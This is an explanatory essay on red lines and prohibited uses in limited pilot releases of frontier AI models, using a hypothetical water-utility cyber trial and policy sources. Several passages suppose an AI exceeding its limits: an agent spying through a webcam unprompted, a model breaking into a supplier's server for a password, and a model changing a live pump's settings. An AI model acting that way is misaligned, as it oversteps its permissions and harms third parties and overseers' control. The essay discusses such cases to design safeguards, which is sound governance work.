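# Red lines and prohibited uses in limited pilot deployments of frontier AI models

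## What counts as a red line, and what counts as a pilot?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies have usually put such models on general sale after finishing their own safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a safety document about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave the model only to a small number of partner organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human steering. Security specialists call such work dual-use because it is useful both to people who defend computer networks and to people who attack them.

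OpenAI also ran restricted releases in May and June. Late in the year, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A restricted release needs rules about what participants may do. Developers, officials and critics tend to call all these rules "red lines", and they use the phrase for at least four different things.

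### Four kinds of limit

Strictly, a red line is a limit that holds no matter how great the benefit of crossing it. If a company would let a customer write a computer worm given a good enough reason, its rule against worms is a default rather than a red line.

The most familiar kind of red line is a limit on use, which means people may not use the model for a given purpose. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity teams, contains a typical one. Participants may not test a computer system unless they own it or have explicit permission. The user has to obey this limit, and the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* notes that enforcement typically comes afterwards, as a penalty for whoever broke the rule.

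The same article, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates limits on use from limits on behaviour, which cover what the model itself must not do even to fulfil a legitimate request. Its example is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence) that spies on someone through a webcam, unprompted, because this would help it finish an ordinary job. One cannot fine a model, so in practice behaviour limits bind the developer, who has to build and test for them, and whoever decides which systems the agent can reach. The World Economic Forum article therefore allows for design requirements before deployment as well as penalties after it.

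A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of dangerous ability that obliges a developer to add safeguards or restrict release. Reaching it doesn't mean anyone has misbehaved. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's published policy on such levels, includes a concrete example. Meta tests a new model on simple hacking puzzles, sorted into categories, and counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts works. If the success rate in any category reaches 75%, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk for the planned deployment and holds that deployment back until it has run harder, more realistic tests. This threshold places obligations only on Meta.

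Access conditions determine who may use a model at all. Daybreak's upper tier, Daybreak Red, is available only to approved business and enterprise organisations. Individuals cannot apply, and a purchase alone does not guarantee access. OpenAI must turn away everyone it has not approved, and approved organisations may not resell their access or extend it to their own customers. Such conditions need not follow from a capability threshold. Anthropic noted, for example, that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general sale did not stem from any requirement in its safety framework.

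A deployment can easily satisfy some of these limits while breaking another. Suppose a vetted engineer at an approved company asks a model to check the company's own network, and the model gets stuck and breaks into a supplier's server to fetch a password. The engineer met the access condition and the use limit, but the model broke the behaviour limit. A developer with rules only for users would have no rule covering what the model did.

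The World Economic Forum article says that a red line should be clear, that crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, and that it should apply in the same way across contexts, places and times. By the last standard, most limits in a trial are not red lines. For example, "defensive security work only" binds the trial's participants for a few months and may then lapse. A ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon is a much better candidate, though the article acknowledges that even this is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge.

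### What makes a release a pilot

A limited pilot is a deployment to selected users for a stated purpose, under closer monitoring than ordinary customers get, after which someone decides whether to widen, change or end it. That final decision matters most. Meta defines a "limited deployment" as the release of a final version to a limited set of vetted and trustworthy outside parties, but the definition doesn't require anyone to review the release later. If such a release continues unchanged indefinitely, it is a restricted product rather than a trial. Meta's "controlled deployment", in which the company gives a model to a small percentage of its product users before everyone else, doesn't quite fit either. A decision does follow, but the company chooses a percentage of users without vetting them or agreeing on a purpose with them.

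The idea of trying a model on a few people first predates the events of 2026. In 2023, Partnership on AI, a body that works with companies, civil society groups and academics, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It advises developers of frontier models to deploy them in "limited, experimental environments" and study their impacts before considering full deployment. It recommends that developers then adapt the deployment to what they have learned and, ideally, keep a record of each round, including what went wrong. It also recommends terms of use that prohibit harmful applications, checks on users' identity and eligibility, and criteria for restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it for repairs, or retiring it. The advice is sensible, but there was little experience behind it at the time, and Partnership on AI itself described step-by-step release as an "emerging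 and less-explored guardrail".

The web version of Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts releases into open access, restricted access, closed development and research release, with no separate category for a pilot. Under it, a developer with a phased rollout should pick the current stage and return to the guidance as plans progress. Current practice doesn't fit these categories neatly, and its main forms differ mainly in who has the power to decide.

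In a gated research preview, the developer chooses the participants and learns from them. Mythos Preview is the standard example, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page describes it as such a preview for organisations that build or maintain critical software. The developer also decides whether to widen access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. Wider access does not have to lead to general release. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It would first refine new safeguards on a less risky model, and it eventually aimed to release models of the same class as Mythos Preview at scale.

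A trusted access programme is more like a membership. Users apply, the developer verifies them, and those who pass get capabilities or reduced blocking unavailable to the public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one with no closing date, and in that respect it hardly resembles a pilot. But such programmes often contain pilots. In the same announcement, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, to defenders of critical infrastructure, and presented it as a way to learn from a smaller set of partners.

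A government-vetted preview gives the state a say in who gets access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers the administration had approved would get the strongest of the models. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's description of the process, in which the company sent names and the government gave feedback. On any of these accounts, OpenAI did not regard itself as free to choose alone, and it said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. In early July, Axios'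 *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models.

Public bodies run or supervise two other forms of pilot. In a trial inside a public agency, some of the agency's own staff use the model for public work, so the people affected by the results, such as benefits claimants, may never have agreed to take part. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the test of a product under adapted rules. This loosens some of the regulation, whereas a trusted access programme loosens the safeguards on the model.

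### Why a small trial can be safer, and why it can be more dangerous

A limited pilot can be safer than a wide release because it has few users and the developer knows who they are. Staff can check identities, read the logs closely, call a participant whose requests look odd, and close one account without disturbing millions of others. They can also demand better security from participants. OpenAI, for example, requires trusted users to protect their accounts against phishing, the theft of login details by deception.

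But pilot participants often get a less guarded model than the public does. OpenAI published a demonstration of the difference. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a published weakness in a web-development tool. The same model with trusted access wrote it. When asked to run the exploit against a live address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and took over a test service.

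Anthropic relied even more heavily on its choice of partners. It monitored the use of Mythos Preview with classifiers, separate automated systems that read exchanges for signs of misuse, but it did not let them block anything, even requests such as the development of computer worms, where it expects innocent uses to be very rare. Anthropic said it did this because the release was limited and targeted, and because trusted defenders needed room to work. In June it released a later model in two configurations: Fable 5, for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

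The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of users, times the chance that any one of them misuses the model, times the damage that a typical misuse does. A pilot greatly reduces the number of users and, if the vetting is good, the chance of misuse, but relaxed safeguards increase the damage. Expected harm will probably still fall in most cases, because the model goes to a few dozen known firms instead of millions of strangers. But the protection then depends on the vetting, which someone with a single stolen login can bypass.

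Vetting also does much less about the model's own behaviour, which can go wrong even when the user is honest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that, beyond what a malicious user might request, one has to consider what a highly capable model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, meaning that it behaved more as the company intended than earlier models did. Anthropic still warned that the model's rare lapses could be very concerning because it was so capable. If the pilot's participants run banks or power grids, any lapses would occur in those systems.

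A trial in which careful professionals use a lightly guarded model is weak evidence about how the public would use a heavily guarded one, because both the users and the product are different.

### An invented trial

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. For twelve weeks, 30 water utilities may use a cyber-capable model to find flaws in their own software. There is a review every three weeks, and at the final one, at the end of week twelve, someone must decide whether more utilities should join.

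All four kinds of limit could apply to a pilot in which utilities use a model to find security flaws. A utility's staff must not point the model at another company's network (use). The model may report a flaw in a pump's controller but must not change a running pump's settings, even if an engineer has told it to fix whatever it finds (behaviour). If the developer wants to switch to a stronger version during the pilot and that version passes a set score on hacking tests, the developer must add safeguards before any utility gets it (capability threshold). A contractor who maintains a utility's computers gets no login unless the developer has approved that contractor by name (access).

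Even in a trial this small, it may be unclear what counts as the utilities' "own software". Many of them might license the same control software from the same supplier. If that software counts as their own, an engineer who finds a flaw at one plant, with permission and for a good purpose, has also found a way into the others.

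## Why fix limits before a trial instead of learning them from it?

People run trials because they don't yet know how a model will behave in real use, so it can seem odd to decide the forbidden uses beforehand. The developer in the water trial could instead supervise the 30 utilities closely and write the rules in week twelve, based on how they used the model.

The argument for writing limits before a trial has four premises. Some harms cannot be undone. The people who run a trial develop a stake in continuing it. Participants and bystanders need to know in advance what may happen. And a breach can be judged fairly only against limits that were written before it occurred. Each premise supports a somewhat different set of limits, and the last one proves less than it seems to.

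### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Learning from a trial means making mistakes and correcting them, so it works only for mistakes that someone can correct. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, an essay on how people manage their own bad habits, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared exercise with smoking. Someone who quits a two-mile run after a mile and a half can start again a few minutes later and lose almost nothing, but "unsmoking a cigarette is harder."

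Limits on mistakes that can't be undone should be set before a trial, because a rule added after such a mistake protects only later trials. If the model writes a confusing report about a pump controller, an engineer can ask for another. But if it sends a working exploit for the utilities' shared control software to the wrong address, nobody can call it back, and every plant that runs the software is exposed until the supplier fixes the flaw.

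This strongly favours caution. The organisers can relax an overly strict limit in week four, after losing three weeks of useful work. But strict limits can also do permanent damage. If a limit stops the model from finding a serious flaw in week two, an attacker may find it in week three. Organisers can easily overlook this harm, because the trial's logs won't include flaws that nobody looked for.

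### The organisers will want to continue

Precommitment means making a decision now and making it hard to change later. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling defined the problem that such devices address. A person knows that his preferences will have changed by the time he has to make a choice, and that he would choose differently if he could make the final decision today. The political theorist Jon Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, summarises the traditional view of precommitment as a cold decision that forestalls hot ones.

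Before the water trial starts, its organisers can easily ban the model from changing the settings of a running pump. By week nine, their staff have put months into the project, several utilities rely on the model's reports, and someone in sales may have promised a wider release. If the model then changes a pump setting and nothing bad happens, everyone with the authority to call this a breach has a reason to call it a misunderstanding, and they may do so in good faith.

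Schelling did not think every change in preference calls for precommitment. People who want different food at breakfast and at dinner are not in conflict with themselves and have no reason to restrict their later choices. Likewise, organisers who loosen a limit in week six because it has been blocking harmless work have learned something from the trial, as they were supposed to. Precommitment is useful against changes in what people want, but it gets in the way when they have only learned something new. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since anyone who wants to continue a trial can point to something it has taught them.

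In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling did not think the earlier self should always win. He noticed that he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, so his writing left out the self that might have preferred to stay there. He had also suggested, in the essay on habits, that a firm resolution may show only that it is easy to be brave when the danger is remote. A lawyer who drafts a pilot's limits without involving a water engineer should probably worry about both points.

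Even a wise limit needs someone to enforce it. As Schelling observed, the law will not enforce a promise that people make to themselves, because they could release themselves whenever they liked. A developer's private resolution to stop after a serious incident has the same weakness. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a book on precommitment, Elster (2000) quotes a remedy from Spinoza, who wrote that kings usually instruct their judges to disregard even the king if he commands something contrary to established law. The equivalent in a pilot would be to give the limits to an outsider on the first day, with instructions to apply them whatever the developer later asks.

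In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), Elster recalls a historian's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. He thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. A pilot's terms could easily follow the same pattern, with pages of duties for the utilities and almost nothing about when the developer must stop the trial, although the developer will be under the most pressure to continue. The argument from precommitment is therefore strongest for limits on the developer.

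### Notice, and a text to judge by

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes legal rules from legal standards by whether they get their content before or after people act. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule because its content is fixed beforehand, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. On Kaplow's analysis, people follow rules announced beforehand more closely than standards that someone will fill in later.

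If the water trial's only instruction were to use the model responsibly, a cautious engineer would leave useful work undone, a bold one would go too far, and neither would learn what "responsibly" meant until somebody complained. With a rule against connecting the model to a running controller, both would know that limit from the start. Writing a rule in advance also saves effort if the same question comes up every day at 30 utilities, because the drafters answer it once. But it is often a waste of time for a question that may come up once in twelve weeks.

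Bystanders have a stronger claim to advance notice than participants do. A utility's customers never agreed to the trial and cannot easily leave it. They and the control software's supplier can object or take precautions only if someone tells them what the model may do. The participating engineers can raise a problem at the next three-week review, where customers are not represented.

Setting limits in advance also makes it possible to judge whether a breach occurred. If the organisers write a limit after reading the logs, they can draw it to fit whatever happened. Hindsight also distorts their judgement, since an improvised repair that seems resourceful when nothing goes wrong will seem reckless if a flood follows. Medical researchers write stopping rules before a trial partly to avoid this kind of problem. But a limit written in advance doesn't have to be a precise prohibition. It can be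 a general standard, provided someone applies it, just as courts judge careless drivers without a complete list of careless acts.

A rule set before a trial doesn't have to be crude. Kaplow treats how complex a law should be as a separate question from whether it gets its content before or after people act. The utilities' rule could forbid any connection to a pump controller unless the controller is on a test bench and disconnected from the water supply.

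But exceptions invite abuse. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, and found that the rule "stimulated lots of token sandwiches" on the way home from skiing, because a sandwich could count as the meal. He concluded that zero is easier to enforce than a flexible ration. A busy engineer might likewise stretch an exception for pumps on a test bench to cover many other pumps.

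### Nobody knows which uses matter

The main argument against early limits is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

A limited pilot is one attempt to escape the dilemma, because it puts a model into real use while the developer can still easily withdraw it. Organisers who fix every limit at the outset lose some of this advantage, because they learn only about the uses they permitted. If the utilities' terms forbade the model to read a supplier's software, it could not find the flaw in the shared control software that the 30 plants most need to know about, and the final report would look excellent despite the omission.

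Rules written early can also be what Kaplow calls overinclusive, forbidding harmless acts, or underinclusive, permitting harmful ones. For example, a drafter who has thought carefully about engineers attacking their neighbours might not have imagined the model breaking into a supplier's server to get a password.

Even a good flat ban can require giving up a lot. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling described the tradition of not using nuclear weapons as an asset to be treasured, and he described what people gave up to protect it. Some engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, and a 1970s proposal would have generated clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed the electricity scheme without argument. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought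 that even "good" thermonuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way. They may well have been right, because he could not say whether the tradition would have recovered once broken. A pilot's ban on one kind of hacking request rarely protects anything as valuable.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with the 25 researchers who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry or nonprofit organisations. The interviewers asked whether any red lines should apply to AI systems that automate AI research. They defined a red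 line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response by developers or governments, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a prohibited use.

The participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk that motivated it. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a safe system might reach it and a dangerous one might not. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

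Participants also worried about timing. One said that a red line set too early could handicap beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when people need it, which is almost exactly the Collingridge dilemma. Another, at a leading AI company, expected any threshold fixed now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it and little would follow. A former employee of such a company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems a fair description of both their drawbacks and their appeal.

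Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how automated AI research has become, and five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds. One wanted people to be able to see what was happening so they could make informed decisions as things developed.

The study is limited as evidence because the sample was small and not random, most of those invited did not take part, and the first author alone developed the themes. The team used Anthropic's Claude to classify participants' positions. The study's subject also differs from a pilot. Verifying that rival companies or countries obey a treaty is very hard, but a developer with 30 known participants can read their logs. A treaty threshold might last for decades, whereas a bad limit in a pilot may last for twelve weeks. Specifying the limit, however, is just as awkward for a water engineer as for a treaty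 negotiator. Transparency allows an informed decision only if the report arrives while there is still something to decide, and even a prompt report that the exploit had gone to the wrong address would come too late.

### When a ban beats case-by-case review

A simple calculation helps to show where the balance lies. Take one category of request, such as requests to write a working exploit. A share p of them is harmful. If reviewers judge each request separately, they pass a harmful one with chance e and refuse a harmless one with chance f. Each harmful use that gets through costs h, and each harmless use is worth b. A flat ban brings neither harm nor benefit, so it is the better choice when

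p × e × h > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × b.

The left side is the average harm per request under review, and the right side is the average benefit. Suppose that p is 0.02, e is 0.2, f is 0.1 and b is 1. Of every 1,000 requests, 20 are harmful and reviewers let 4 of them through. The other 980 are harmless and reviewers let 882 through. A ban would prevent the 4 harmful uses but also block the 882 harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if a harmful use does more than about 220 times as much harm as a harmless use does good.

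If a typical harmless answer saves an engineer one hour, the ban is the better choice once a typical harmful answer does damage equivalent to more than 220 hours of work, which is less than six weeks for one person. A harmful answer involving a city's water could easily do that much damage, but the result depends heavily on the numbers.

| Situation | p | e | f | The ban wins once h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
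| Original example | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 220 |
| Better vetting of participants | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 2,250 |
| Reviewers who miss far less | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | about 2,200 |
| Reviewers who are merely stricter | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 245 |

Good vetting weakens the case for a ban roughly tenfold, which is a reason to let pilot participants do things the public may not. Stricter review achieves very little by itself, because if reviewers halve the number of harmful requests they miss by refusing half of all harmless ones, the case for a ban barely changes.

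The formula assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If 5% of harmful requests got through anyway, the threshold in the original example would rise from about 220 to about 290. The formula also treats p and e as fixed, although a determined attacker will find out what reviewers accept and reword requests accordingly. It leaves out the staff time that review takes and what the organisers learn from it about the requests. Finally, it adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same people, even though the engineer saves the hour and the town loses its water.

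A more basic problem with waiting for the trial to supply the numbers is that it may be too small to detect rare harmful requests. Suppose the utilities make 1,000 requests in some category and none is harmful. If the true share of harmful requests were 0.3%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the organisers can't confidently rule that share out. With the same reviewers as in the original example, a 0.3% share would justify banning any use whose harm exceeds about 1,500 times the benefit. Twelve weeks without a harmful request can therefore support permitting moderately risky uses, but they provide almost no evidence about whether to permit the worst ones, so for those the organisers have to rely on what they knew before the trial.

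### Which limits should come first

Limits should be set before a trial when a single failure could outweigh thousands of successes, be irreversible, or harm people who never agreed to take part. In the water trial, these include the bans on touching another company's network and on changing a running pump. The developer's own obligations should also be set beforehand, especially its obligation to halt the trial after certain events, because it will find them much harder to accept in week nine.

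Other limits can wait if mistakes would do little harm, show up quickly and affect only the participants. The organisers don't need to decide on the first day how many scans a utility may run each night, or whether the model may draft repairs for an engineer to test. They can start by reviewing requests case by case and write a rule once they have seen some. They should still settle beforehand who will write the rule and what evidence that person will consider, or the people with the largest stake in the trial will end up deciding.

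The control software that the utilities share needs some limits fixed in advance and others adjusted during the trial. Forbidding the model to read the software would make the trial much less useful, so the organisers could allow that under review and adjust the rules as they learn. But before the first scan, they should decide who may receive a working exploit for the software and how soon the supplier must be told about it.

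## How must a limit be worded so that people can apply it?

Even if the organisers of the water trial fix a limit before the first scan, engineers may not know what it forbids. Under a ban on "offensive purposes", for example, an engineer couldn't tell whether she may write a working exploit to convince her manager that a flaw is real.

A rule that people could apply would have four parts. It would define its terms, so that "offensive" meant the same thing at all 30 utilities. It would depend on something people can observe, such as whether a machine's owner has given signed permission, rather than on what an engineer intends. It would name a person to decide doubtful cases, since no definition covers everything. It would state the consequence of a breach, so that the developer doesn't have to invent a penalty while the utility argues for a lighter one.

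It also helps to settle what happens while the named person is deciding. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international meetings of AI scientists, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that red lines will not be crossed. In a pilot, the equivalent rule is that a doubtful test waits for approval. This delays a harmless test by a few hours, but without the rule, the engineer in the greatest hurry makes the decision by running the test.

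### "Defensive", "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous"

Some of the most common phrases in debates about red lines are hard to turn into a rule that people can apply. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his colleagues say a red line should forbid something well-defined and measurable, but they admit that some of their nine candidates fall short. For example, defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and discrimination law protects different groups in different countries. Their candidates on computer break-ins and surveillance have a simpler test, which is whether the act was authorised.

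That test works fairly well for deciding when probing a computer system is "defensive". An engineer's scan and an attacker's scan can be identical, so a rule about purpose requires reviewers to guess at motives. But computers have owners, who can give written permission. OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies on ownership or permission, which avoids this guesswork and may have been chosen for that reason. A drafter still has to specify what the permission covers, since an owner who agrees to a scan hasn't necessarily agreed to an attack.

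The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers a contrasting example. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, and it urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One of its sample red lines would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that systematically find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. A government might be able to judge that over a year, but an engineer who must decide within days whether to run a scan could not.

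Authorisation is much less useful for deciding when lawful data analysis becomes "mass surveillance". A police force might buy phone-location records, collect public social media posts, and ask a model to combine them into profiles of everyone who attended a march. Each step would be lawful and authorised by the same government that wants the profiles. The Global Call's sample wording prohibits the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, a principle that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted. They probably found it easier to agree because they did not have to decide how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass".

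A more specific wording came from a closed session on red lines at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and law in London in December 2025. The session included 76 experts from 16 countries, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* presents their proposals as having notable support but not full consensus. One proposal would bar the use of AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. This covers the march, but not a police force that profiles a whole city to find burglars, which many people would also call mass surveillance.

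A contract could add a test that an auditor can check against the logs. For example, it could forbid using the model to profile named people whom no investigator already suspects. Any such test will be somewhat arbitrary, and it won't suit every country, because countries disagree about what justifies suspicion. I expect most drafters to find the extreme case obviously unacceptable and to disagree about nearly everything short of it.

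The phrase "fully autonomous weapon" causes similar trouble, and both phrases appeared in limits that Anthropic refused to remove from a Pentagon contract in early 2026. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine for the last 500 metres to the target. A drone is not fully autonomous in the ordinary sense if a person chose its target, but nobody can call it off if the operator has lost the radio link by then.

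The Global Call's example requires "meaningful human control" over weapons that kill, which leaves open whether the drone is allowed. Participants in the Athens session proposed requiring explicit human confirmation before any lethal attack. A log can show whether someone confirmed an attack but, as the participants recognised, it can't easily show whether that person used any judgement or simply approved the machine's suggestion. The proposal also doesn't specify how long before the strike a person may confirm it.

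The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and for limiting their use to military objectives. This bases part of the test on the target rather than the operator's state of mind. The target is easier to observe, but someone still has to define "autonomous weapon".

### Limiting what a model can do, or what people do with it

A drafter can avoid some of these problems by limiting the model's abilities instead of its uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts prohibitions by their target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, regardless of what anyone uses it for. A use prohibition covers a particular application, and an outcome prohibition covers a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

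Whether a limit applies to capabilities, uses or outcomes affects when anyone can enforce it. A developer can test for a capability before release. Nobody can enforce a limit on use until people start using the model, and a limit on outcomes depends on incident reports and liability after harm has occurred.

Testing a model before release requires a pass mark. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that developers' thresholds are largely qualitative. A typical threshold is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift", or significant extra help, to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think this identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

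One remedy is an uplift study, which compares people working alone with people using the model. Participants in the Athens session suggested such studies for measuring manipulation, with a third condition in which the AI does the whole task. Schwab and colleagues found these tests in only two of the 101 laws, strategies, guidance documents and proposals they examined.

Even an exact score threshold doesn't measure danger directly. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well potential targets can defend themselves. Test scores may also mix several skills, and they become uninformative once most models score near the maximum. Meta's 75% threshold on hacking puzzles is therefore a fairly indirect guide to the harm a model could do at a water company.

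Banning the model's ability to find and exploit flaws would defeat the purpose of the water trial, because the utilities need that ability. The trial has to rely instead on limits on use and on the model's behaviour. But no utility needs a model that can help with biological weapons, so the developer can test for that ability beforehand and block the subject with almost no effect on participants.

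### What governments have written

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Kenya, Japan and the European Union. By 30 July 2026 they had found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 addressed a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, which are the limits a developer could test before release. None of the 127 set a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

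The study also found that many rules lack the details people need to apply them. About 56% of the prohibitions did not specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, over half relied on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, named a different monitor. Absolute bans did worst, with 27 of 39 naming no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to such bans usually appearing in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to someone's reputation.

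Drafters have worded limits on a single risk, the loss of human control over an AI system, in different ways. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that can stop the system immediately. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice bars developers from proceeding in certain circumstances. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, so a developer that complied with one wouldn't know whether it complied with the others.

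These figures describe the texts, not their enforcement. The study leaves out defence and national security, where some of the most important limits may be unpublished. Its jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, not at random, and do not include the United States or China.

### Agreement on subjects, but not on wording

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six subjects came up at each: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They call this "potential convergence", which seems a fair description. Agreeing that offensive hacking belongs on a list is much easier than agreeing when a scan becomes an attack. The campaign deliberately endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to later talks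 between scientists and diplomats, but it asks that any treaty contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

Those negotiators can find little to copy in existing law. Schwab and colleagues studied civilian rules and found one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

The Athens participants covered much the same subjects and added human rights and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They proposed that AI may recommend actions on infrastructure, including water systems, but never carry them out without human intervention. An engineer in the water trial could not apply this as worded, because a strict reader might count a scan as an action and stop the model from testing even a spare controller on a bench, while a lenient reader might accept one click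 on "approve all" as human intervention.

Many participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical verification, and there was strong consensus that models should be independently tested before deployment. For weapons of mass destruction, several preferred to build on existing treaties, which would at least give drafters prohibitions that many governments have already accepted.

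United Nations officials have mostly been asking governments to start this work. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). On 21 November, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but the forum works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel objected. The chair of the talks defended the outcome as a way to determine which weapons to ban and which only to regulate (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

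Two days later, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Global Call's deadline was then five weeks away, so anyone who starts a pilot in early 2027 will probably have to write their own definitions.

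### One clause, three versions

The water trial needs a clause on which systems a utility may test. A vague draft might read: "Participants may use the model only for defensive security work." An over-narrow draft might read: "No participant may use the model to run an exploit on a pump controller that is moving water." A workable draft takes more words:

> A utility may use the model to examine only the machines on its signed list and the software installed on them. The utility may list a machine that belongs to someone else only if the owner has agreed in writing to this kind of test. The model may write or run an exploit only for a listed test machine that has no link to the water supply and no network connection except to the model. These limits cover everything the model does, whether or not anyone asked for it. In doubtful cases, the test is on hold until the safety officer, whose name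 and telephone number appear below, decides in writing. If a utility or the model breaks a limit, the developer suspends that utility's access the same day, and the safety officer decides within five working days whether to restore it.

Five requests from engineers show how the drafts differ.

| Request | Vague | Over-narrow | Workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the control software on a listed machine and report its flaws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
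| Write an exploit and run it on a listed, isolated test controller | Depends on the reader | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the exploit on a working pump at 3 a.m. to convince a manager | Depends on the reader | Refused | Refused |
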